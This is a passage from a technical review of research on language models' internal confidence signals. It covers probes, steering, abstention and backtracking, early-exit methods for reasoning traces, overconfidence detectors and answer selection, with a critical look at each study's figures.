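Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will later choose to give its answer better than it predicts whether that answer is correct. Kumaran also tested this on four reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version), Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, using four benchmarks. The finding held in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC.

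This difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 0.7, its ratings perfectly predict whether it answers, but they predict correctness only as well as the model can judge its answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that was predictable from the probability the model gave its chosen option. In the non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Part of the rating thus seems to reflect the decision to answer or withhold, not the evidence for the answer.

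That control is weaker for reasoning models. After a long trace, the probability of the chosen option is a poor measure of the evidence. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than this probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both. The reasoning models also had their own traces in context when they rated the answer and when they decided whether to give it, so a remark such as "I'm fairly sure" in the trace could have influenced both the rating and the decision.

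Kumaran examined the internal states of only two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and neither wrote long reasoning. In Gemma 4, a linear probe on the state right after the answer, before the model had seen the request to decide, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. A probe at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal formed while the model was answering. The directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

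### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The results so far show that a signal inside the model predicts whether it will abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to show that changing the signal changes the decision. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, again without written reasoning. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered toward high confidence.

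The size of the effect is less surprising given how they built the direction. They contrasted cases where the best answer's probability was far above that of the abstain option with cases where it was only slightly above. The direction therefore already included a preference for answering over abstaining. In a further analysis, they attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers. But the model always picked its most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same as abstaining less often.

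Steering mostly changed how often the model answered. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93.0%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering toward low confidence had made the model withhold mainly its wrong answers, accuracy on the rest should have been much higher.

Other evidence makes it more plausible that models use confidence to decide whether to abstain when researchers don't intervene. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in a separate run that had no abstain option. That confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Explicit rules for when to abstain worked less reliably. When the researchers told Gemma to abstain below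 a given confidence level, it abstained in under 5% of cases until the level reached 80%, and they had to try 20 rewordings to find an instruction it followed well.

Kumaran's experiment with Gemma 4 avoids part of the problem with the direction. He built the direction by contrasting answers the model had rated high in confidence with answers it had rated low, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, and removed the component it shared with answer probability. Steering toward low confidence still increased abstention. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. This is better evidence that a signal behind the rating also affects the decision to abstain, though it comes from 200 test questions and a single model.

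### Steering the decision to re-check

In a reasoning trace, the closest equivalent to this decision comes after each intermediate answer, when the model either stops or keeps checking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They collected 9,424 finished traces on mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, and used a language model to find the sentences where the trace reaches an answer and could plausibly end.

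The traces repeatedly returned to the same answer. The table's last two columns show the average number of intermediate answers that steering removed or added when it began partway through a trace.

| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Intermediate answers in those traces | Intermediate answers in all traces | Steered toward high confidence | Steered toward low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
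| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 | −6.21 | +6.01 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 | −1.98 | +4.93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 | −4.36 | +3.31 |

According to the abstract, about 87% of traces contain only one distinct answer. These traces still repeat it often, proposing it about 6.4 times on average. The abstract gives this figure as about eight, which is the average for all traces. Cheng and colleagues don't count hedged guesses such as "Maybe the answer is 53". A model probably abandons such guesses more often than firm answers, so the count may understate how often it changes its answer.

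#### Building the direction

At each intermediate answer, the researchers inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and computed the expected digit score. They split the cases at the median score and took 100 from each side. The direction is the difference between the average hidden states at the end of the inserted sentence:

v = mean(h for high ratings) − mean(h for low ratings)

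They then removed the inserted sentence and added or subtracted v at the last token of an intermediate answer. Normally, a word such as "wait" or "but" follows at least half of the earlier intermediate answers and at most about 2% of the last ones. Adding v lowered the probability of such a word by 0.22 to 0.34 across the three models, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. A direction that Cheng and colleagues built specifically to separate last answers from earlier ones had effects of about the same size.

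Steering along this second direction, from strong negative to strong positive, moved the stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. Cheng and colleagues conclude that confidence influences backtracking but the signal for stopping does not influence stated confidence. It would be more accurate to say that the signal for stopping has little influence.

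The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, but they changed backtracking by similar amounts. Later layers can evidently respond to both. Similarly, Miao and Ungar's finding that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are perpendicular doesn't rule out that both affect the same behaviour.

#### Effects on whole traces

A model that skips "wait" could still start re-checking a sentence later, so changing the next word does not necessarily change the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues therefore also steered every new token after an intermediate answer. On average across the three models, steering toward high confidence removed 4.18 later intermediate answers and 1,323 tokens, while steering toward low confidence added 4.75 answers and 2,511 tokens.

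Cheng and colleagues report that steering caused little loss of accuracy, but they chose its strength for each model partly to keep accuracy stable, and strong steering could make the text degenerate. A fairer test used one fixed, weak setting from the start of the trace. Steering at this setting shortened the traces by 8.4 to 20.0% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Olmo lost the most on the AIME 2026 competition, where its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. They suggest that the added confidence made the model skip useful checks at early steps.

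Steering also changed the wording. In one example, Olmo had proposed 107 and immediately expressed doubt about it. When steering increased the confidence signal, Olmo instead wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and ended the trace. This is evidence that one signal can influence both how sure the text sounds and whether the model keeps reasoning.

The text also affects when a model stops. When the researchers left the hidden states alone and inserted a confident sentence after an intermediate answer, such as one saying that the model is sure of it, the share of traces that ended soon afterwards rose 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as with steering on a single token. But a neutral sentence restating the answer accounted for 39 to 67% of that rise, so repetition alone seems to encourage a model to stop. Steering was better than inserted text at preventing a backtracking word right after the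 answer, and strong steering was better than an inserted hedge at making a model doubt an answer it was about to accept.

#### Whether the model uses this signal itself

Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that the direction normally controls the decision. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how far unsteered hidden states lay along the confidence direction and whether the model then stopped. The hidden measure's rank correlation with stopping was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the stated rating. The difference was greatest in traces that ended with a wrong answer, where the hidden measure still correlated with stopping (0.36 and 0.58) but the stated rating hardly did (0.09 and −0.03).

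In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the hidden measure did not correlate with stopping, although steering worked well. The two models where it did correlate were trained with reinforcement learning, while this one was trained on R1's traces. Three models are too few to attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. Low confidence also doesn't always keep a model reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found traces that end in resignation, where the model writes that it has spent a lot of time and will go with its current answer.

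Cheng and colleagues built the confidence direction from the model's own ratings, not from whether its answers were correct. Given Kumaran's results, the direction may represent the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than its estimate that the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether steering along the direction of a correctness probe, such as one of Zhang and colleagues' probes, would change backtracking in the same way.

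### Willingness to stop and the ability to correct

In the study that found signs of error behind confident text, Yuan and colleagues steered hidden states along a signal for correctness. They also patched hidden states, replacing those from one run with those from another. Neither method reliably repaired wrong reasoning.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the two studies changed different signals and measured different outcomes. Yuan and colleagues tested whether changing a signal that separates right from wrong answers makes answers correct, while Cheng and colleagues tested whether changing one that separates high from low ratings makes the model stop.

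A model can become less likely to stop without becoming better at finding its mistake. In the trace that arrives at 53, steering toward low confidence might make the model write "Wait" and recount. If it again counts 33 and 20 without subtracting the overlap, it will get the same answer. A general signal that something is wrong does not identify the missing subtraction. Cheng and colleagues reported no gain in accuracy from the extra 2,511 tokens of checking, which is consistent with this.

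The models also differ in what they can do with such a signal. Most models that Yuan and colleagues tested write a solution once, in numbered steps, and seldom re-check it, so even a signal that could trigger a check would have had little chance to do so. A failure to repair answers in these models is therefore weak evidence that the signal has no effect in reasoning models. A direct test would steer a reasoning model along both directions at the same intermediate answers, and record whether it re-checks and whether it corrects a wrong answer.

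Checking depends on identifiable parts of at least one small reasoning model. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model tries out combinations and writes whether each one works. Switching off as few as three attention heads disabled this checking, so those heads are necessary for it. But CountDown makes checking unusually simple, because the model only has to compare its result with a target in the prompt. The question about multiples of 3 or 5 supplies no target, so the model could not use such a comparison to detect that 53 is wrong.

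## Using hidden confidence to stop reasoning early

A reasoning model often keeps checking an answer long after it first wrote it, and every extra token costs time and money. Early exit means ending the reasoning before the model would end it itself. With a correctness probe, the procedure has three steps:

1. Each time the model writes an intermediate answer, compute the probe's score from the hidden state.
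2. If the score is above a chosen threshold, stop and return that answer.
3. Otherwise let the model continue. If no score passes the threshold, use the model's own final answer.

Suppose the model counts the multiples of 3 or 5 again, forgets the overlap at first, and writes five intermediate answers over 1,000 tokens:

| Intermediate answer | Tokens so far | Correct? | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
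| 53 | 200 | no | 0.82 |
| 53 | 350 | no | 0.64 |
| 47 | 600 | yes | 0.88 |
| 47 | 800 | yes | 0.94 |
| 47 | 1,000 | yes | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the procedure stops at the first answer. It saves 80% of the tokens but returns 53, which is wrong. The score would have dropped to 0.64 after the next check if the reasoning had continued. With a threshold of 0.85, the procedure passes over both 53s, stops at the first 47 and saves 40% of the tokens.

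### Stopping at an answer that is probably correct

Zhang and colleagues tested early exit with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, using a probe trained on the same kind of problem. Without early exit, the model got 88.6% of the 500 test problems right. A confidence threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a net loss of two correct answers. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and left accuracy at 88.6%.

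They also compared the probe with a fixed stopping point, which ends every trace after the same number of intermediate answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe's accuracy was 87.4%, while a fixed stop that used about as many tokens reached roughly 82.5%. The probe clearly helps, but a fixed stop is easy to beat because it gives easy and hard problems the same number of attempts. A signal that only recognized easy problems would also beat it. A harder test would compare the probe with a rule that stops once the model has given the same answer twice in a row, which needs no probe. In the invented trace, that rule would return 53 after 350 tokens.

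The estimated savings are also somewhat optimistic. Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold on the test problems themselves, so choosing 0.9 because it preserved accuracy relies on information that wouldn't be available in practice. They also applied the procedure to finished traces in which they had already located the intermediate answers. A live system would have to find those answers while the model is writing, and the 24% doesn't account for that extra work.

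### Stopping when the final answer is predictable

Boppana and colleagues instead stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as their answer probe gave one of the four options a probability that reached a set threshold. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. Keeping 97% means that a model that normally gets 90% right would drop to about 87%. On GPQA-Diamond's 157 test questions, that loss is three or four correct answers.

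The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. They most likely come from other thresholds, looser on MMLU-Redux and stricter on GPQA-Diamond, but the abstract doesn't give the thresholds. "Up to 30%" is also hard to reconcile with a saving of 50% unless it assumes a smaller loss of accuracy. The figures of 68% and 50% are more useful because each is reported with a threshold and an accuracy.

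In this method the probe also supplies the answer. When its confidence reaches the threshold, the system stops the model and returns the probe's highest-scoring option. This works because the questions are multiple-choice and the probe has one output for each of the four options. On an open question, the system would have to make the model answer early, and that answer can be worse than the one the model would eventually have given. Even on multiple-choice questions, the user gets a letter without an explanation.

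*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* trains a similar probe to find the "commitment boundary", the sentence after which forced answers no longer change. Finding it directly requires forcing an answer after every sentence, which takes far too much compute for normal use, so the probe estimates it from the hidden states as the model writes. The paper measures how often the probe fires exactly at the boundary and how often it fires too early. Stopping with the probe beat cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. A fixed percentage is again a weak baseline, and it can't be used in practice because a trace's full length isn't known in advance.

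### Stopping once the answer has appeared

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect whether the model has already written its eventual final answer. In the invented trace, the final answer is 47 and first appears at token 600. Tokens before that are labeled 0, and later tokens are labeled 1. The labels don't depend on the correct answer, so a trace that ends in 53 is equally usable.

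The probe is a copy of the model's last layer with a small classifier on top. It gives a score at every token, and TERMINATOR stops the reasoning when at least six of the last ten scores exceed 0.7. To make the training labels, Nagle and colleagues had another language model find where each of about 110,000 traces first derives its final answer. This worked for about three quarters of the traces. The discarded traces were longer (median 5,691 tokens versus 3,037), so the training data underrepresents long reasoning. Writing and labelling the traces took about 1,400 GPU-hours for each model.

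With Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR cut tokens by about half on MATH-500, and accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.7%. On AIME 2025, it cut tokens by 24%, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 69.4%. Nagle and colleagues report the AIME saving as 29% because they average the percentage saved on each problem, which gives short traces as much weight as long ones.

Running the probe at every token lowers Qwen3-8B's speed from 151.5 to 135.2 tokens per second. On a sample of problems from MATH-500, the benchmark with the largest savings, the average time per problem still fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. On GPQA-Diamond, TERMINATOR saved only 12% of the tokens, which would shorten the total time by about 2% at the lower speed.

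### Signals that need no trained probe

DEER, the method of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), uses the model's output probabilities to decide when to stop reasoning. Whenever the model is about to write "Wait", DEER makes it write a trial answer instead. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER then calculates confidence by averaging the highest token probability at each position of the trial answer. If the two digits of "47" have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is 0.94. If the confidence passes the threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise, the model returns to the point where it was about to write "Wait" and continues reasoning.

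A single high value can be a fluke, as with the first 53 in the invented trace. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore add up evidence over several steps. They also force a trial answer after each step, and compute the average entropy H of its tokens, which is low when the model is sure what to write. In their data, entropy typically stays high for a while and then drops sharply. From 100 sample traces they estimate how H is distributed before the drop (f₀) and after it (f₁), and then apply CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a sequence:

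Zᵢ = log [f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ)]

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ), starting from S₀ = 0

Z is positive when the entropy at a step looks more like the values after the drop. The model stops reasoning when the running total S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the values of Z are −0.8, 1.5, −2.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3. Then S is 0, 1.5, 0, 1.2, 2.6 and 3.9, so the model stops after the sixth step. The high value at the second step has no lasting effect because the third step returns S to 0.

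With CUSUM, average accuracy across three models and three benchmarks fell from 64.3% to 63.1%. DEER reached 59.8% in the same tests and saved slightly fewer tokens. The paper's token counts imply an average saving of 10.1% for CUSUM. The abstract gives 11.1%, but that is the figure for one of the models. In a timing test on AIME 2025, CUSUM used 19% fewer tokens and reduced the time per problem by 17%, from 504 to 419 seconds, so the trial answers added little time.

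Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, use the model's own rating of its reasoning to decide when to stop. Their system checks when the model writes "Wait", "Alternatively" or a similar phrase, provided at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. It copies the question and the reasoning so far into a separate prompt, where the same model rates from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient to answer the question. They set the threshold for stopping at 100, because lower ones ended the reasoning too soon. Across five benchmarks, this cut token use by 29 to 35%, depending on the size of the model, and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points.

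Asking for the rating in a separate prompt seems to matter. When Xiang and colleagues asked for it inside the trace, Qwen3-14B used 3,254 tokens per MATH-500 problem instead of 2,247 and was slightly less accurate (94.2% against 95.0%). They conclude that the model judges a trace better in a separate prompt than while writing it. That is plausible, but the two prompts also differ in wording, and the test covers only one model and one benchmark.

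### Comparing the methods

Two of these studies tested Qwen3-8B on the same benchmarks, and both included DEER.

| Study | Stopping method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GPQA-Diamond tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERMINATOR | None | 91.1% | 5,037 | 58.0% | 8,594 |
| TERMINATOR | DEER | 79.9% | 2,602 | 50.3% | 8,553 |
| TERMINATOR | TERMINATOR | 90.7% | 2,425 | 55.7% | 7,543 |
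| Sufficiency rating | None | 94.4% | 5,067 | 60.1% | 8,861 |
| Sufficiency rating | DEER | 93.4% | 2,549 | 57.1% | 8,306 |
| Sufficiency rating | Sufficiency rating | 94.0% | 2,359 | 59.6% | 7,942 |

The two results for DEER on MATH-500 use almost the same number of tokens but differ by 13.5 points in accuracy. The gap is even larger for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, where DEER's accuracy was about 28% in tests by Nagle and colleagues and 69% in tests by Xu and colleagues. One possible reason is that DEER has a second condition for Qwen3 models, which must write their end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell when Xiang and colleagues removed this condition. Nagle and colleagues may have left it out, since they mention only the probability threshold when they describe DEER. A large lead over DEER is weak evidence for a new method unless the researchers ran DEER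 properly.

Comparing each method with the unstopped model from the same study is safer. On that basis, the sufficiency rating saved about as much as TERMINATOR (53% against 52% on MATH-500, and 10% against 12% on GPQA-Diamond) and lost no more accuracy. It needs no labelled traces or hidden states. So the savings from probes don't by themselves show that hidden states contain information the model cannot express, since a written rating can save about as much. However, the model must reread its trace for each rating, while a probe reuses hidden states the model has already computed.

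Running times depend heavily on the software. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the sufficiency rating cut the time per problem from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds, but DEER raised it to 4.2 seconds even though it used 42% fewer tokens. Their version of DEER made all problems in a batch wait for each other before each check. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, DEER cut running time by 9%.

### Do the savings show that the reasoning was wasted?

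Zhang and colleagues conclude from the reduction in text that models encode whether an answer is correct but use this information inefficiently, and so overthink. The reduction shows that a system with a trained probe can remove some of the text with little loss of average accuracy, but not that the removed text was useless or that the model should have detected that it was.

Average accuracy can hide lost corrections. Suppose a model gets 886 of 1,000 problems right with full reasoning, and early exit cuts off 30 traces that would have corrected a wrong answer and 30 that would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Accuracy stays at 88.6%, although 60 results have changed. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals, so the equal accuracy they found at a threshold of 0.9 could mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out. If the lost corrections are mostly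 on hard problems, early exit is worse for users who care about those problems.

Nagle and colleagues define the ideal stopping point as the first appearance of the eventual final answer, and find that accuracy stays flat when they cut traces after that point. This follows almost automatically from the definition, because any correction that changes the answer comes before the stopping point. They acknowledge that their labels therefore contain no examples of a useful correction after it. In the invented trace, a reader has to reach the end to know that the first 47, not the first 53, was a good place to stop.

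A check that usually confirms the answer may still be worth making. Suppose a probe correctly gives 1,000 answers a 90% chance of being right, and a further 300-token check of each answer would fix 25 of the 100 errors. Each correction would then take 12,000 tokens. Accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points, which is within the range that *First Try Matters* measured for the text after a model's first answer. Whether that gain justifies the extra tokens depends on the task, and setting the confidence threshold for stopping effectively means deciding how many tokens to use per correction.

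Early exit can also look better than it is when the full reasoning has a tight token limit. In an example from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, a model finds the correct answer, gets a different result with another approach, and then checks back and forth until it runs out of tokens without answering. Stopping early turns this failure into a correct answer. Xiang and colleagues varied the limit from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and their method was more accurate than full reasoning at every limit except the highest. This is an advantage for anyone working within such a limit, but some of the failures under full reasoning might have become correct answers with more tokens.

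#### Thresholds on new problems

A threshold chosen on one kind of problem may fail on another. Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe is badly calibrated on AIME, so a threshold of 0.9 would probably accept many wrong answers there. Boppana and colleagues' answer probe for GPT-OSS, trained on MMLU-Redux, was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Suitable thresholds can also differ between models. When Nagle and colleagues tested an older method that stops reasoning with a linear correctness probe, they used thresholds of 0.65 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for a Ministral model of the same size. They attribute the lower threshold to the Qwen probes' systematically lower scores, but they also accepted a higher risk of stopping wrongly for Qwen.

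TERMINATOR's errors on new material were less harmful. A version trained only on programming problems kept 96% of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, so it saved almost nothing but did little damage. TERMINATOR sometimes stopped too soon on hard problems from a familiar subject. In about a third of the AIME 2025 traces, the final answer first appeared in the last fifth of the text, and TERMINATOR typically stopped before reaching it.

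Even a well-calibrated probe can stop too often on wrong answers, because a long trace gives it many chances to make a mistake. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote about 11 intermediate answers per problem on AIME 2025. If all 11 were wrong and each had an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold, the probe would stop on a wrong answer 43% of the time. In practice the same answer often recurs and gets similar scores, so the risk is lower, but it still grows with the number of attempts. Good calibration over all answers therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the answers where the probe stops, so researchers would have to measure how often those answers are correct.

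#### Settled answers and correct answers

Boppana and colleagues' probe, TERMINATOR and CUSUM all look for signs that the model has settled on an answer or has already written its final one. If the model has settled on 53, they will stop and return 53. A correctness probe that gives 53 a score of 0.2 would let the reasoning continue. That helps if the model later corrects for the overlap. Otherwise, the system generates the whole trace and still returns 53. An answer probe is the better choice for reproducing the model's usual answers with less computation, while a correctness probe can also stop at a right answer that the model would have abandoned later.

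Low entropy is a sign that the model has settled on an answer, but many settled answers may still be wrong. In the sample traces that Xu and colleagues examined, accuracy rose from under 20% before the drop in entropy to over 60% after it.

Predicting whether a model's current answer will match its final one is also difficult. The older method that Nagle and colleagues tested has a second version that makes this prediction. On AIME 2025, it cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning to 55% of its length, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 43.1%. Accuracy would have hardly changed if the answers at which it stopped had usually matched the final ones. The version that predicts correctness kept 82% of the length and reached 65.8% accuracy. Because the two versions stopped at such different points, these results don't show which is better to predict.

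*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* advises against using early probe confidence alone as evidence that a model has settled on an answer. It recommends also checking whether the model would give that answer at that point, whether it would still do so later in the trace, and whether changing the hidden states changes the outcome. A live system could make the first check by forcing an answer and the second by waiting for a few more steps, though waiting would reduce the computation saved. Han and colleagues' result on words about to be written is another reason to wait, because a probe that reads a single token could stop the model just as it is about to name an option it would later reject.

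## Flagging overconfident and underconfident reasoning

A system that scores confidence from both the hidden states, using a probe, and the text can flag reasoning that sounds more or less certain than the hidden states suggest. The flag is useful only if it leads to a better action, such as withholding the answer, looking for more evidence, choosing another attempt or asking for a revision. Most tests of these actions use the probe or another internal signal without comparing it with the wording, so they show what the internal signal can contribute but not whether the comparison adds anything.

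### Building the detector

The detector needs a correctness probe, a text score such as the stated confidence, and labelled answers that played no part in training the probe. Both scores must concern the same answer at the same point in the trace. Researchers then rescale each score to match the accuracy they observe, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The detector subtracts the rescaled probe score h from the rescaled text score t:

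D = t − h

It might flag the reasoning as overconfident if D is above 0.3 and underconfident if D is below −0.3. The right cut-off depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate, and researchers should choose it using labelled answers too.

Suppose a model doesn't account for the overlap, arrives at 53 and states 95% confidence. If 80% of the answers given that rating in the labelled data were right, t is 0.80. With a probe score of 0.20, D is 0.60 and the detector flags overconfidence. In another trace, the model reaches 47 but gives it a rating for which only 55% of answers were right, so t is 0.55. If the probe score is 0.90, D is −0.35 and the detector flags underconfidence.

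Rescaling removes any overconfidence that is the same for every answer. If a model always states 95% and is right 70% of the time, the rescaled confidence t is always 0.70. D then exceeds 0.3 whenever the probe score is below 0.40, so the detector depends only on the probe score. Readers still see 95%, so a detector meant to find misleading text should compare the probe score with the original number.

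The two scores can combine in four ways:

| | Text sounds sure | Text sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| High probe score | Agreement: the answer is probably right | Underconfident: the text doubts an answer that is probably right |
| Low probe score | Overconfident: the text asserts an answer that is probably wrong | Agreement: the answer is probably wrong, and the text gives some warning |

The table applies only to a correctness probe. A high score from an answer probe is no reason to trust the answer.

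To find errors, a system should estimate the chance that an answer is right from both scores together, rather than rely on the gap between them. An answer with a text score of 0.95 and a probe score of 0.55 has a gap of 0.40. An answer that gets 0.30 from both has no gap, but it is more likely to be wrong. The gap is better for finding answers whose stated confidence needs correcting.

The probe score and the text score can differ even when both are well calibrated. Suppose a probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.9, of which 90 are right, and another 100 a score of 0.5, of which 50 are right. The text score is 0.7 for all 200 answers, of which 140 are right. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 0.2 on every answer. On unfamiliar problems, the two scores can also agree but be miscalibrated. If both are 0.9 for 100 answers and only 60 are right, the detector finds no mismatch,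 although both scores are far too high. Detecting that error requires labelled answers from the new problems.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers but also 20% of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. This would still be a fairly good detector. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, its AUROC would be about 0.88, compared with 0.84 for Zhang and colleagues' probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH.

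The same detector's flags would be right much more often on harder questions. If 400 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would raise 320 correct flags and 120 false alarms, so 73% of its flags would be right. If 100 were wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 9% for half of the flags to be right.

A detector with many false alarms can still save work. A person who checks the 260 flagged answers finds one error for every 3.25 answers, compared with one for every ten when checking at random. Of the 740 unflagged answers, 20 (2.7%) are wrong. But a system that automatically rejects every flagged answer would discard 180 correct answers along with the 80 errors.

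Flags for underconfidence can look accurate by chance, because they are meant to find right answers and most answers are right. If 60% of a model's hesitant answers are correct, flagging hesitant answers at random succeeds 60% of the time, so a detector has to beat that rate to be useful.

### Declining to answer

A system that can abstain gives only the answers it ranks as most likely to be correct, and its coverage is the share of answers it gives. Kirin tested this on 614 answers to synthetic logic questions. One version ranked the answers by features such as length and token probability, and the other also used a probe on the hidden states. At 70% coverage, adding the probe raised accuracy on the accepted answers from 88.4% to 92.6%, or about 32 errors instead of 50 among 430 answers. The gain averaged 2.9 percentage points over all levels of coverage, and at 95% coverage it was within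 the noise.

The text given to this probe often already stated the conclusion, and the probe's predictions may partly reflect how hard the question was. Neither is a problem for abstention, because the system decides after the model has finished and only has to avoid errors. However, simple facts about the question might work as well as the probe. Kirin did not compare the probe with stated confidence.

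Sampling several answers can remove the need for a probe. Kirin found no measurable gain from adding a probe on the first 48 tokens to a baseline that used the agreement among four finished answers, along with other features of the answers and questions. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 among answers that agreed with all the other readable samples, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so it had few errors to catch. The probe's main advantage is that it gives a score before the samples are finished.

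### Deciding which questions need reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a way to route questions before the model reasons about them. Sarfati and colleagues force their 32-billion-parameter forecaster to answer at once, take its eight most probable answers, and compute the entropy of their probabilities. They then divide 302 forecasting questions into thirds:

| Entropy of the immediate answer | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Proposed action |
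|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% | Answer at once |
| Middle | 35% | 39% | Reason |
| High | 9% | 13% | Retrieve more evidence |

For the working system, Sarfati and colleagues train a classifier on the entropy, the probability of the top answer, its lead over the next one, and the number of distinct answers. The model answers at once if the classifier's score is above a cut-off and reasons otherwise. This used 30 to 47% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and accuracy stayed within about one point on every set of questions. A rule based on stated confidence did worse because, they explain, stated confidence follows a question's difficulty more than whether reasoning would change the answer.

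Losing at most about a point is less impressive given that skipping reasoning altogether loses only 1.9 points on the main test set. The case for the three actions is also weak. Reasoning adds four points at high entropy, the same as in the middle group, although Sarfati and colleagues write that it barely helps there. They did not test retrieval, so we don't know whether more evidence would help with high-entropy questions. The method uses the model's output probabilities and does not probe its hidden states.

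Kirin used a probe to set the looped model's depth for each question, from one to four passes through its layers. On 50 test questions, the probe never clearly beat a random assignment with the same mix of depths.

### Choosing among several answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest predicted chance of error. The table shows accuracy with 12 samples:

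| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One trace, always taking the likeliest token | 60% | 70% |
| Random choice among 12 | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one of the 12 is right | 88% | 91% |

The probe for the 3-billion-parameter model has an AUROC of 0.953 across problems, yet it trails majority vote by 13 points when selecting answers. Selection requires ranking answers to the same problem, which the probe does much less well, as the earlier within-problem test showed. The probe also scores each trace separately, so it does not account for how many others reached the same answer, as majority vote does. Adding the probe scores of all traces that share an answer would combine the two signals.

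Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report better results from choosing at each step. They first test which attention heads best distinguish true from false reasoning steps, then train a linear classifier on the outputs of the best ones. During reasoning, the model proposes several next steps, and the system keeps the one with the highest combined score:

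score = 0.5 × c + 0.5 × p

Here c is the classifier's confidence that the step is true, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the step's tokens. Suppose one candidate step is "33 + 20 = 53", with p = 0.80 and c = 0.30. Another subtracts the overlap, with p = 0.60 and c = 0.75. Their scores are 0.55 and 0.675, so the system continues from the step that subtracts the overlap, even though the model gave the other step a higher p.

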